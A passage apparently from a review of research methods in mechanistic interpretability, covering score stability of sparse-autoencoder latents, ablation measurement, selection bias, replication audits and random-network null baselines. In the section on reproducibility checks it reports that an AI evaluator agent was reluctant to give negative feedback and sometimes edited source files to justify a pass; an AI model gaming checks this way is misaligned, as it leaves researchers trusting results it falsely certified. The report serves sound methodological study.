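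Architecture also differs from the other factors in the comparison, because a researcher can score the same latent on five draws, but a latent in one architecture has no matched counterpart in another. The architecture component can therefore reflect only differences between whole groups of latents, and a group's average can be precise even when individual scores are noisy. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.76 for a standard autoencoder and 0.60 for a Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested sets of latents. With 250 latents each, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.03, so the gap is about five standard errors. If both architectures use the same draw, a shift that affects all latents should largely cancel in the difference.

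The average detection score on Apertus-8B was 0.70 for the BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.62 for the Matryoshka one. The paper also describes the architecture differences on this model as small, but by its own figures this gap seems to be at least half a standard deviation, which is medium-sized on the scale it uses. The gap might not be due to architecture, because the BatchTopK autoencoder's average simulation score ranges from 0.49 to 0.67 across several experiments with the same corpus and explainer.

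The evidence therefore supports their warning against comparing scores from papers with different pipelines, but it is a much weaker argument against comparing two architectures within one carefully controlled pipeline.

### Specialised latents and other scorers

Low agreement between corpora can reflect a real property of a latent. One Pythia latent's description was about bacteria and infection on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub code, with a high simulation score on both. Another latent's description was about products and services on the Pile, where it scored 0.81, and about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, where it scored 0.44. The second latent may do something different in encyclopaedic text.

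Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which they consider similar. This is only partly convincing, because the Pile is a mixture of many kinds of text. Scoring the latents on two separate samples of the Pile would have shown how much the scores vary when the domain stays the same.

The study used one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer per model. Some evidence on scorers comes from *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method for autoencoders. It scored 128 latents from each autoencoder with GPT-5-mini and again with GPT-5. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. These suggest that the two scorers rank latents similarly, but both models come from OpenAI, and a correlation doesn't show whether one gives higher scores overall.

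Even a perfectly stable score may be a poor measure of how good a description is. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 small latents on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most activating passages there are cut so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from code. If the marks in the incorrect examples are placed randomly, the rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.880. The language models rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong, so they may not have used this shortcut, but a scorer can do well on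 the test without reading the description.

### A stability check with a low bar

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check for researchers to run before interpreting a difference in scores. The researchers repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, preferably the draw because changing it takes few resources, and then calculate the ICC and the lift of the top-$k$ lists. The ICC should be at least 0.5 and the lift at least 2. Either figure would satisfy the stability item on their reporting checklist. Five draws for Pythia-160M took about six hours and 6,000 calls to a language model.

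None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model. The threshold for the lift, however, is very low. With 250 latents, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one latent on average, which is hardly enough for anyone who wants to study those ten. Reporting the number of shared latents would be clearer.

The ICC also depends on which latents are in the sample. Including some latents with very low scores would raise it, even if every score were as noisy as before. Researchers should therefore also report the typical change in a single latent's score.

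### When the autoencoder decides where to measure

Ablation effects don't need a description or a scorer. To switch off latent $f$ at token $t$, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the model's activation $h_t$:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - a_f d_f,$$

where $a_f$ is the latent's activation and $d_f$ is its decoder vector. The effect is the resulting change in the model's predictions for the next token. Researchers usually measure it at the token where the latent is most active, which depends on the autoencoder.

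In a single-author preprint from the consultancy Devoteam, Noël trained six autoencoders for each of two Gemma models, using the same seed and changing one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. When two autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B were compared, only 13.9% of latents were most active at the same token in both. Choosing at random from the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536, because there were more tokens to choose from.

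Noël then split the variance in the measured effects into parts. The important part is the interaction between latent and autoencoder, which is large when a latent matters more than others in one autoencoder but not in another. Noël measured the effects first at each autoencoder's own preferred tokens, then at shared tokens where the latent was active in all six autoencoders.

| Model | Latents | Interaction at each autoencoder's own tokens | Interaction at shared tokens |
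|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% of variance | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means that the interaction was too small to detect, because the method sets negative estimates to zero. Noël also tried another rule for choosing shared tokens, since the first rule favoured tokens on which the autoencoders agreed. The interaction stayed at 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so the size of the reduction partly depends on the rule.

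Measuring at shared tokens clearly makes the autoencoders agree more, but the reason is uncertain. Some tokens may be sensitive to almost any change, perhaps because the model's next-token prediction is uncertain there. All six autoencoders would then show a large effect at those tokens, whichever latent the researcher switched off. Switching off unrelated latents at the same tokens would test this.

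The 13.9% figure also depends on same-numbered latents corresponding across all six autoencoders. These latents started out identical, but training moved many of them a long way. In the autoencoder with unrestricted training, a typical decoder vector ended up with a cosine similarity of 0.23 to its starting point. In another, Noël kept the similarity at 0.80. Two vectors with those similarities to the same starting point can have a similarity of at most about 0.77 to each other, and possibly far less. Some of the disagreement about tokens may therefore come from latents that no longer correspond.

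This problem doesn't affect the Gemma Scope autoencoders, because Noël paired their latents by decoder similarity. Pairs of autoencoders selected the same token for 30% to 48% of the matched latents. That is much better than 13.9%, but most latents would still be measured at different tokens.

### A retraction and a protocol

An earlier version of Noël's paper concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent, because it varied so much between autoencoders. That analysis measured each autoencoder at its own preferred tokens, so it couldn't separate the effect of changing the latent from the effect of changing the token. Noël retracted the conclusion after repeating the measurements at shared tokens.

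Noël reports withdrawing five claims during the project. Every proposed mechanism that had held up with 96 passages failed with 384, although each had been statistically significant and replicated across subsets. The subsets came from the same small collection of text, so agreement between them did not show that the results would hold on other text.

The paper recommends four practices for anyone who reports an ablation effect:

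1. **State the token and how many tokens were measured.** In an early analysis of Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens for the same latent made up 67% of the variance, compared with 17% for differences between latents.
2. **Divide the effect by the size of the change to the activations.** Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained autoencoder with similar ones in an untrained one. Without the division, the trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. With it, they had 1.69 times the effect. Both results were statistically significant.
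3. **Leave out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text.** Including that marker changed the explained variance of one released autoencoder from 0.86 to −3.5.
4. **Report results for several reasonable training choices.** The advantage of freely trained autoencoders over partly frozen ones ranged from almost nothing (1.007 times) to 2.3 times, depending on which two autoencoders Noël compared.

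The experiments cover only Gemma models and small training runs. The first recommendation takes almost no extra work, though. Noël also suggests that a latent's effect may be better reported as a distribution over the tokens where it is active than as a single number.

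## What do single cases and chosen examples show, and do they replicate?

Many well-known results in mechanistic interpretability come from a single prompt, latent or attention head. How much such a case proves depends on how general the claim is. One couplet can support the existence claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance when writing it, which concerns one mechanism in one model on particular prompts. It is very weak evidence for the general claim that language models choose their rhymes in advance.

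### Existence claims and general claims

To support an existence claim, a researcher has to show that the mechanism operated in the case studied. This usually means changing the supposed mechanism, then checking that the output changes as predicted and that a similar change elsewhere in the network doesn't have the same effect. The researcher doesn't need a large sample of prompts, because the claim covers only the prompts tested.

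For a general claim, the researcher has to name a population, draw cases from it without regard to how well they turn out, and report all of them. Suppose the mechanism is present in all of $n$ randomly drawn prompts. The calculation is the same as for a latent that reappears in every retrained autoencoder, so the lowest share of all prompts that this result leaves open at the 95% level is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

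If a mechanism appears in ten out of ten randomly sampled prompts, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its frequency is 0.74, so it could still be absent from about a quarter of prompts. Showing with the same confidence that it is present in at least 95% of prompts takes 59 out of 59. The calculation doesn't apply to hand-picked prompts, however many there are. A claim about language models in general also requires testing a sample of models, including copies trained from different random seeds.

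Case studies are still worth publishing, partly because one counterexample can refute a universal claim. When Wang and colleagues disabled the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. That case refutes the assumption that a component matters little if disabling it changes little. It also gave other researchers a hypothesis to test, and they have since looked for the same kind of self-repair in larger models.

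Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is a long collection of case studies of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, it graphs how units similar to an autoencoder's latents influenced one another and the model's output. In one case the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead. This refutes the claim that language models never choose a later word in advance. The paper states that its few poems are not meant to show how widespread such planning is.

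They also report that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small part of what the model was doing, and the graphs describe a substitute model that imitates the original imperfectly. The success rate is itself limited as evidence because the same researchers chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying. Still, without it, readers who saw only a dozen successes might assume that the method usually works.

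### The largest of 50 effects

Selection can produce a convincing case out of nothing. Suppose a researcher patches 50 components, none of which has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the 50 estimates has an expected value of

$$0.1 \times \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_{50})] \approx 0.1 \times 2.25 \approx 0.22,$$

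where each $Z_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Treating this component as the only one tested would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.42, which excludes zero. The chance that at least one of the 50 intervals excludes zero is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

| Components tested, none with an effect | Expected largest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.22 |
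| 144 (all attention heads in GPT-2 small) | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

Researchers usually patch every component on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated and the largest estimate is somewhat smaller than it would be with independent errors. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error and reduces the expected largest estimate by half, to 0.11. But the interval also becomes half as wide, so a false finding is just as likely.

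Measuring the chosen component again on fresh prompts removes the problem, because its expected estimate is then zero. A researcher with no fresh prompts can choose the component on one half of the data and measure it on the other, but measuring on half the data raises the standard error from 0.1 to 0.14.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. If a component has a true effect of 0.10 and researchers publish it only when the estimate is significantly above zero, the published estimates could average about 0.25. An accurate replication would find less than half the published effect, even though the effect is real.

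### Choosing the texts and the tasks

More examples from the same source may not reveal a selection problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier Google language model, separately in four datasets, including Wikipedia articles and books. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious theme within one dataset but a different theme in another. Anyone who used only one dataset would have seen a clear and consistent pattern.

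Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which each cover a narrow range of English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Van der Ben and colleagues found a latent whose description was about bacteria on one corpus and computer viruses on another, which suggests that sparse autoencoders have not removed the need for such tests.

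Researchers can select tasks in the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether probes trained on autoencoder latents were better than ordinary probes. It used 113 classification datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, and a paper that reported only those would have made the method look successful.

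Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these wins were useful by comparing two toolkits, one with only ordinary methods and one with autoencoder probes added. For each dataset, they picked the method in each toolkit that did best on validation data, then scored it on test data. Adding the autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage. Some wins are expected by chance, since each of six equally good methods would come first on about 19 of 113 datasets. The team also found other apparent successes, such as detecting badly labelled datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results. They do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

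Räuker and colleagues objected in their 2023 survey *Toward Transparent AI* that interpretability researchers often evaluate a method by hand-picked examples of its best results, and wanted them to include random or deliberately difficult cases. Casper, a co-author, repeated the criticism in a series of posts the same year. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite Casper for their guideline to test on random samples or the full data and report negative cases.

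A chosen example can still help readers understand what a latent or circuit does, and a random one may be hard to follow. Authors can print both if they state how they chose each and how many examples they looked at.

### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Selection wasn't the problem in a dispute over small networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing $b$ and then $a$ gives a third reordering, $ab$, which the network has to predict.

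In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks multiply matrices. In their account, the network represents each reordering by a matrix $\rho$, with $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest for $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

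In 2024, Stander and colleagues found instead that the networks sort reorderings into cosets, equal-sized classes built from a smaller group inside the larger one. The simplest example is sorting reorderings into even and odd by the number of swaps they need. An odd reordering combined with an even one is always odd, which rules out half the candidates. A network that combines enough of these partial answers can identify the correct reordering. Stander and colleagues presented their disagreement with the earlier paper as an example of how difficult interpretability research is.

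The simplest non-trivial $\rho$ is a single number, +1 for even reorderings and −1 for odd ones. Multiplying these numbers gives exactly the same information as sorting by class, so evidence that a network tracks this information fits both accounts equally well.

A third team, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (not the Wu and colleagues who proposed CEAP), reconciled the two earlier papers. They found structure in the networks that neither paper had described. According to Lan and colleagues, both papers were partly correct, but differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

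Wilson Wu and colleagues also introduced a common test, in which they turned an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proof had to use fewer computations than checking every input. For the reorderings of five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. In the other networks, either their explanation was incomplete or the proof was too loose, which limits the general claim.

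More seeds or narrower error bars would not have settled this dispute, because the two teams' measurements did not distinguish between their explanations.

### Checking research by running its code

Reproduction means rerunning the original code and data, while replication means testing the claim again with new data, seeds or code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) attempted both on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Only ten were published projects by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, ten by repeating known studies, such as the one on the IOI circuit, and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

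Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is itself an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code. It uses yes-or-no checks to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. It evaluated each project three times, and a failure in any run counted as a failure.

The table gives the results for the consistency checks. The last row is calculated from the published average.

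| Check | Share of the 30 projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests | 80% |
| Code carries out the stated plan | 23% |
| Authors justify their choices and conclusions | 23% |
| Effects are clearly larger than the baseline or normal variation | 7% |
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 3% |

All 20 projects by AI agents failed the first check, while six of the ten by human researchers passed. The larger audits lack this kind of count, but it is a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the human pass rate runs from 26% to 88%, and the ten projects were not a random sample.

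Over 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project can fail even if its results are correct. The checks cover whether every block of code runs without an error and whether any block is redundant or irrelevant. AI researchers often fixed their early errors in later blocks, and the human evaluators agreed with the agent on redundancy in only 30–40% of cases.

Some individual failures were more serious:

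- **Missing code.** A published project on removing concepts from a model lacked the scripts for its probing experiments and its tests against attacks.
- **A broken file.** In a published project on how models represent characters' beliefs, one notebook could not be opened.
- **An unstated subset.** An AI agent's report on how a model predicts acronyms gave a correlation of 0.66. The agent had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72.
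- **A conclusion against the evidence.** Another agent wrote that its results strongly supported its IOI circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- **A selected result.** One agent credited a neuron with a support value of +0.13 across several tasks, but the number came from the translation task alone. Human evaluators caught this and MechEvalAgent did not.

The acronym example failed because the two correlations differed by more than the permitted 5%. If the original correlation was calculated across those 20 examples, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The agent should have disclosed the subset, but the difference isn't evidence that the finding is wrong. A fixed tolerance is a poor test of agreement when nobody has calculated how much the correlation should vary.

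Bai and colleagues report that MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans found, and 51 more. When it could read only the written report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. This is good evidence that running the code matters. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, one assigned to each project, and they also rated the quality of the agent's judgements. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because the per-project averages in the appendix add up to about 137 additional issues.

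The generality checks are very weak. A finding passes if the agent can confirm it in at least one example on a new model, and the agent has up to three attempts to choose a suitable model or dataset. A pass shows only that the finding holds in one other case. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee that results will transfer to other models. They also describe the agent as reluctant to give negative feedback, and in early runs it sometimes edited source files to justify a pass.

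### Repeating experiments on other models

In experiments on introspection published in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had added to their activations, and could partly control their own activations when instructed. The company called this introspective ability "highly unreliable and limited in scope". Recent replications have had different results for the two findings.

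The finding about control has replicated well. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* comes from the fellowship of Second Look Research, an organisation that repeats published AI safety experiments. The team asked models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, and measured how closely the activations matched a direction for that word. In all 14 open-weight models tested, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, the match was above the baseline when the prompt told the model to think about the word.

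They used a stricter baseline than zero similarity: the 95% range of similarities for unrelated words, which shows how large a match can be when the word plays no part in the prompt. The Gemma models' results were very noisy unless the average activation was subtracted, and they report those results with and without the subtraction. One secondary result did not clearly replicate. Anthropic had seen a larger effect in less capable Claude models, but the replication found no clear trend with size and had too few models in each family to rule one out.

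A separate replication, *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, found a weaker version of the same effect. Agreement between independent teams using related methods on different models supports a general claim much better than more prompts on Claude would have.

The evidence on detecting added concepts is mixed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure on one of the largest open-weight models. The author concludes that this ability is not a general property of large models trained as assistants, and tentatively suggests that it comes from Anthropic's particular training. A single failure is enough to support the first conclusion, at least for the measure used, because one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The second needs much more evidence, because Claude and Llama differ in many ways besides that training.

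The author also cites other researchers who found signs of detection in open models by measuring shifts in the models' logits. The logits can shift slightly without the model naming the concept in its answer, so the two results don't contradict each other. The methods also differ in their prompts. Anthropic's results relied on one particular multi-turn prompt, while *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source (2025)* varied the prompt's format and found the effect to be narrow and sensitive to the prompt.

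Even a result that replicates may have another explanation. *Introspection or entropy?* repeated, on open-weight models, the experiment that adds a concept to a model and asks whether it has noticed an added thought, then asked unrelated factual questions as a control. If adding a concept simply makes a model less certain, a model that would otherwise almost always answer "no" would answer "yes" more often to any question, including the one about an added thought. The paper traces the shifts in answers to how confident the model was in "yes" or "no" before the intervention. Repeating the original experiment alone could not have revealed this, because its prompt had only one question for which "yes" counted as success.

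Another team in the Second Look fellowship repeated a study of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers exploit this interference when they make small changes to an input to get a wrong answer. The team reproduced all three of the study's main claims in small networks. The table shows how often networks with five internal dimensions still gave the right answer under attack.

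| Classes per dimension | Published paper | Authors' released code | New implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

All three columns support the claim that networks become much more vulnerable as they pack in more classes. The exact values are less reliable, especially in the second row. The new implementation used a stronger attack with random starting points, which the paper describes but the released code lacked. The comparison has no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell how much of the remaining difference is due to random seeds.

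*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition (2025)* also showed, in independent experiments, that superposition can control robustness in small networks. None of these repeated studies gives a replication rate for the field, because the researchers chose which papers to repeat and which results to write up.

### Selection, missing intervals and differing methods

Researchers can easily describe all of these disagreements as failures to replicate, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

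| Result | Main cause of the disagreement | Check that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 50 patching effects disappears on new prompts | Selection | Measure the chosen component on new data |
| BERT neuron has a different theme in each dataset | Selection of texts | Compare several datasets before naming a concept |
| Autoencoder probes win on some datasets but not overall | Selection of tasks | Report all datasets, and choose methods on validation data |
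| Acronym correlation changes from 0.66 to 0.72 | Missing interval, after an undisclosed choice of examples | State the subset and its uncertainty |
| Matrices or cosets in group-operation networks | Differing methods | Apply a common test to both explanations |
| Llama does not report an added concept, but other open models show signs of detection | Differing methods and models | Use both measures on the same models |
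| Accuracy under attack differs between implementations | Differing methods, with missing intervals | Match the attack settings, then vary the seed |

The missing scripts and the broken notebook fit none of the three categories, because they prevent anyone from attempting a reproduction. Selection is the hardest cause to detect from a paper alone, because the omitted cases don't appear in it. Intervals are easier to add later if the raw results are public.

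### Continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues argue that much of the information needed to judge a paper appears only after peer review, in blog comments, chat servers and private messages. Small corrections and failed replications rarely become papers, and newcomers may never find them. Their position paper, published at the ACL conference in 2026, proposes to collect this material in three connected systems:

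1. **A reviewing platform.** Researchers could post replications, negative results, criticisms and partial results at any time, and others could continue the work.
2. **Guidelines.** Users would propose rules such as running a particular test on every circuit, then debate them with links to experiments. The guidelines would remain open to revision.
3. **Records of what each claim depends on.** If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following it.

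AI agents would help trace these dependencies and run code, and people would check the agents' work. A version of the third system could also give each claim an estimated probability. The estimate would be only as reliable as the weights and evidence behind it, and an original study without intervals would be a poor starting point.

Anthropic tried something similar on a small scale in 2026, when it invited outside comments on a paper about the "J-space", a set of internal directions for words that a model is ready to output. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two neuroscientists point out that the paper's first draft did not establish whether concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. Later analyses partly addressed this, and the commentary marks the passages that discuss findings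 made after its own first draft. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Unlike the users of an open platform, these reviewers were invited by the company whose work they were reviewing.

The main drawback of continuous reviewing is the time it takes researchers. Bai and colleagues found that a human evaluator needed an average of 3.35 hours to check one published project. At that rate, checking 100 projects once would take 335 hours, or about eight full working weeks, and running a new experiment would take longer than a check. Authors currently get little career benefit from this work. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for small contributions would help, but they acknowledge that the platform needs active users it doesn't yet have.

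To answer the objection that standards would restrict researchers, they propose only minimal guidelines and justify each one. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Their proposal leaves several practical questions open, including who would govern the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them, and how reviewers could check claims about the largest models, which are too expensive to test exhaustively.

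## Would the method also find something where there is nothing to find?

A narrow confidence interval shows that a method gives nearly the same answer every time, though that answer may be wrong. Suppose a probe identifies positive film reviews from a model's activations with 70% accuracy, varying by at most one point either way across seeds and samples of reviews. If a probe on an untrained copy of the model also reaches 70%, the accuracy is no evidence that the model has learned to represent sentiment. A null baseline like this one repeats the analysis where the claimed structure is absent.

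### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each small volume of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. With 10,000 volumes and a significance threshold of 0.1%, for example, about ten would pass by chance.

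Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability researchers have a similar problem with deeper causes. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary) correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. The paper also cites earlier work showing that autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction can give plausible explanations of random networks.

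The two BERT results probably have different causes. At a 5% threshold, about one component in 20 passes by chance, as in the salmon study, and a correction for multiple tests would remove most such results. The probe's accuracy could well remain significant after that correction, because even a random network gives each word a fixed starting vector. Reviews containing "awful" are mostly negative, so the probe can learn which words go with which label. Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, the random network's activations do contain information about sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

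Méloux and colleagues start from a simple remedy, which is to compare the trained network with randomised copies. One way to do this is:

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record the result $T$, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Give $R$ copies of the network new random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each, including training the probe.
3. Count how many of the random results $T_1, \ldots, T_R$ are at least as large as $T$, and compute

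$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \geq T\}}{R + 1}.$$

With 19 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With one copy it is 0.5, so a single random network can expose a problem but can't show that a result is significant. When Méloux and colleagues formally tested probing results against random networks, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the effect sizes.

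They nevertheless call correcting these artefacts "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a better result on the trained network shows only that training mattered. They want researchers to test an explanation against explicit, plausible alternatives. In the dispute over networks that learn group operations, for example, the useful comparison was between an explanation based on matrices and one based on cosets. Both would probably have passed a comparison with a random network easily.

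To make such comparisons precise, they treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. The researcher chooses a distribution $\mu$ of questions, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. For a circuit, a question might be what the network outputs when someone patches certain heads, and the permitted explanations would be all possible circuits. The best explanation $e$ has the smallest expected error

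$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $q(C)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the task is non-identifiable, and the researcher should report the whole set or a probability distribution over it. The result still depends on the choice of questions, and different questions may favour different explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this, since they think the right explanation depends on its purpose, and they describe their framework as tentative.

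### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known null baseline for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each of several Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Vectors for the input tokens | All other weights |
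|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Untrained | Starting values | Starting values |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned values | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix |
| Re-randomised except token vectors | Learned | Random, as above |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the first four versions, a token has the same starting vector wherever it occurs. The noise control removes this consistency, so its latents can't reliably respond to particular words.

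Heap and colleagues calculated fuzzing scores for 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures, such as explained variance, were also broadly more similar between the trained and random versions than between either of these and the control.

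The high scores for random networks are correct. If a latent is active on every occurrence of "Tuesday" and nowhere else, the description "the word Tuesday" predicts its activity perfectly, even in a network that has learned nothing. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the score as evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the current title emphasizes the metrics.

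The paper offers two explanations for why a random network has such interpretable latents. Text may already consist of many features that each occur rarely, and random layers may preserve this structure. Or random layers may amplify the structure or create it. The paper uses toy networks to argue that both explanations are plausible, but doesn't establish which is correct. The noise control does suggest that the scores depend on each token having a consistent vector.

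A different measurement separated the trained from the random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in the texts that activate it most. The entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token, and with base-2 logarithms it is 3 for a latent that responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later latents stand for more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex with depth.

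However, the noise control also had high entropy, because its latents respond to no particular token. High entropy is therefore evidence of abstraction only if the latent also has an accurate description. Stability across seeds may also help, since Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in autoencoders trained on a random GPT-2.

The autointerpretability score also separates trained from random networks in some settings. Bricken and colleagues found this for one-layer transformers in 2023, and Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for the random versions of their smaller models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept need not be rare. But the gap between the scores of trained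 and random networks narrowed as models grew, and researchers mostly want to use these scores on large models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. This baseline tests whether the autoencoder's own learning matters.

They first used synthetic data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the BatchTopK autoencoder,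 only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and still capture most of the activity. This matters much more to someone looking for a rare concept than to someone who wants a good reconstruction.

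Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder, because real features are correlated. That isn't certain, because their synthetic data are unusually crowded. The number of active features is 20% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% for a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with 160 active latents.

For real activations, they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, each under one of three restrictions. The first fixed the decoder vectors at random values. The second let the decoder vectors move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder vectors at random values. They trained everything else as usual. The table gives results with 160 active latents, except that the probing row uses 225 and the range for causal editing covers several settings.

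| Measure and type of autoencoder | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Autointerpretability, BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent, BatchTopK | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

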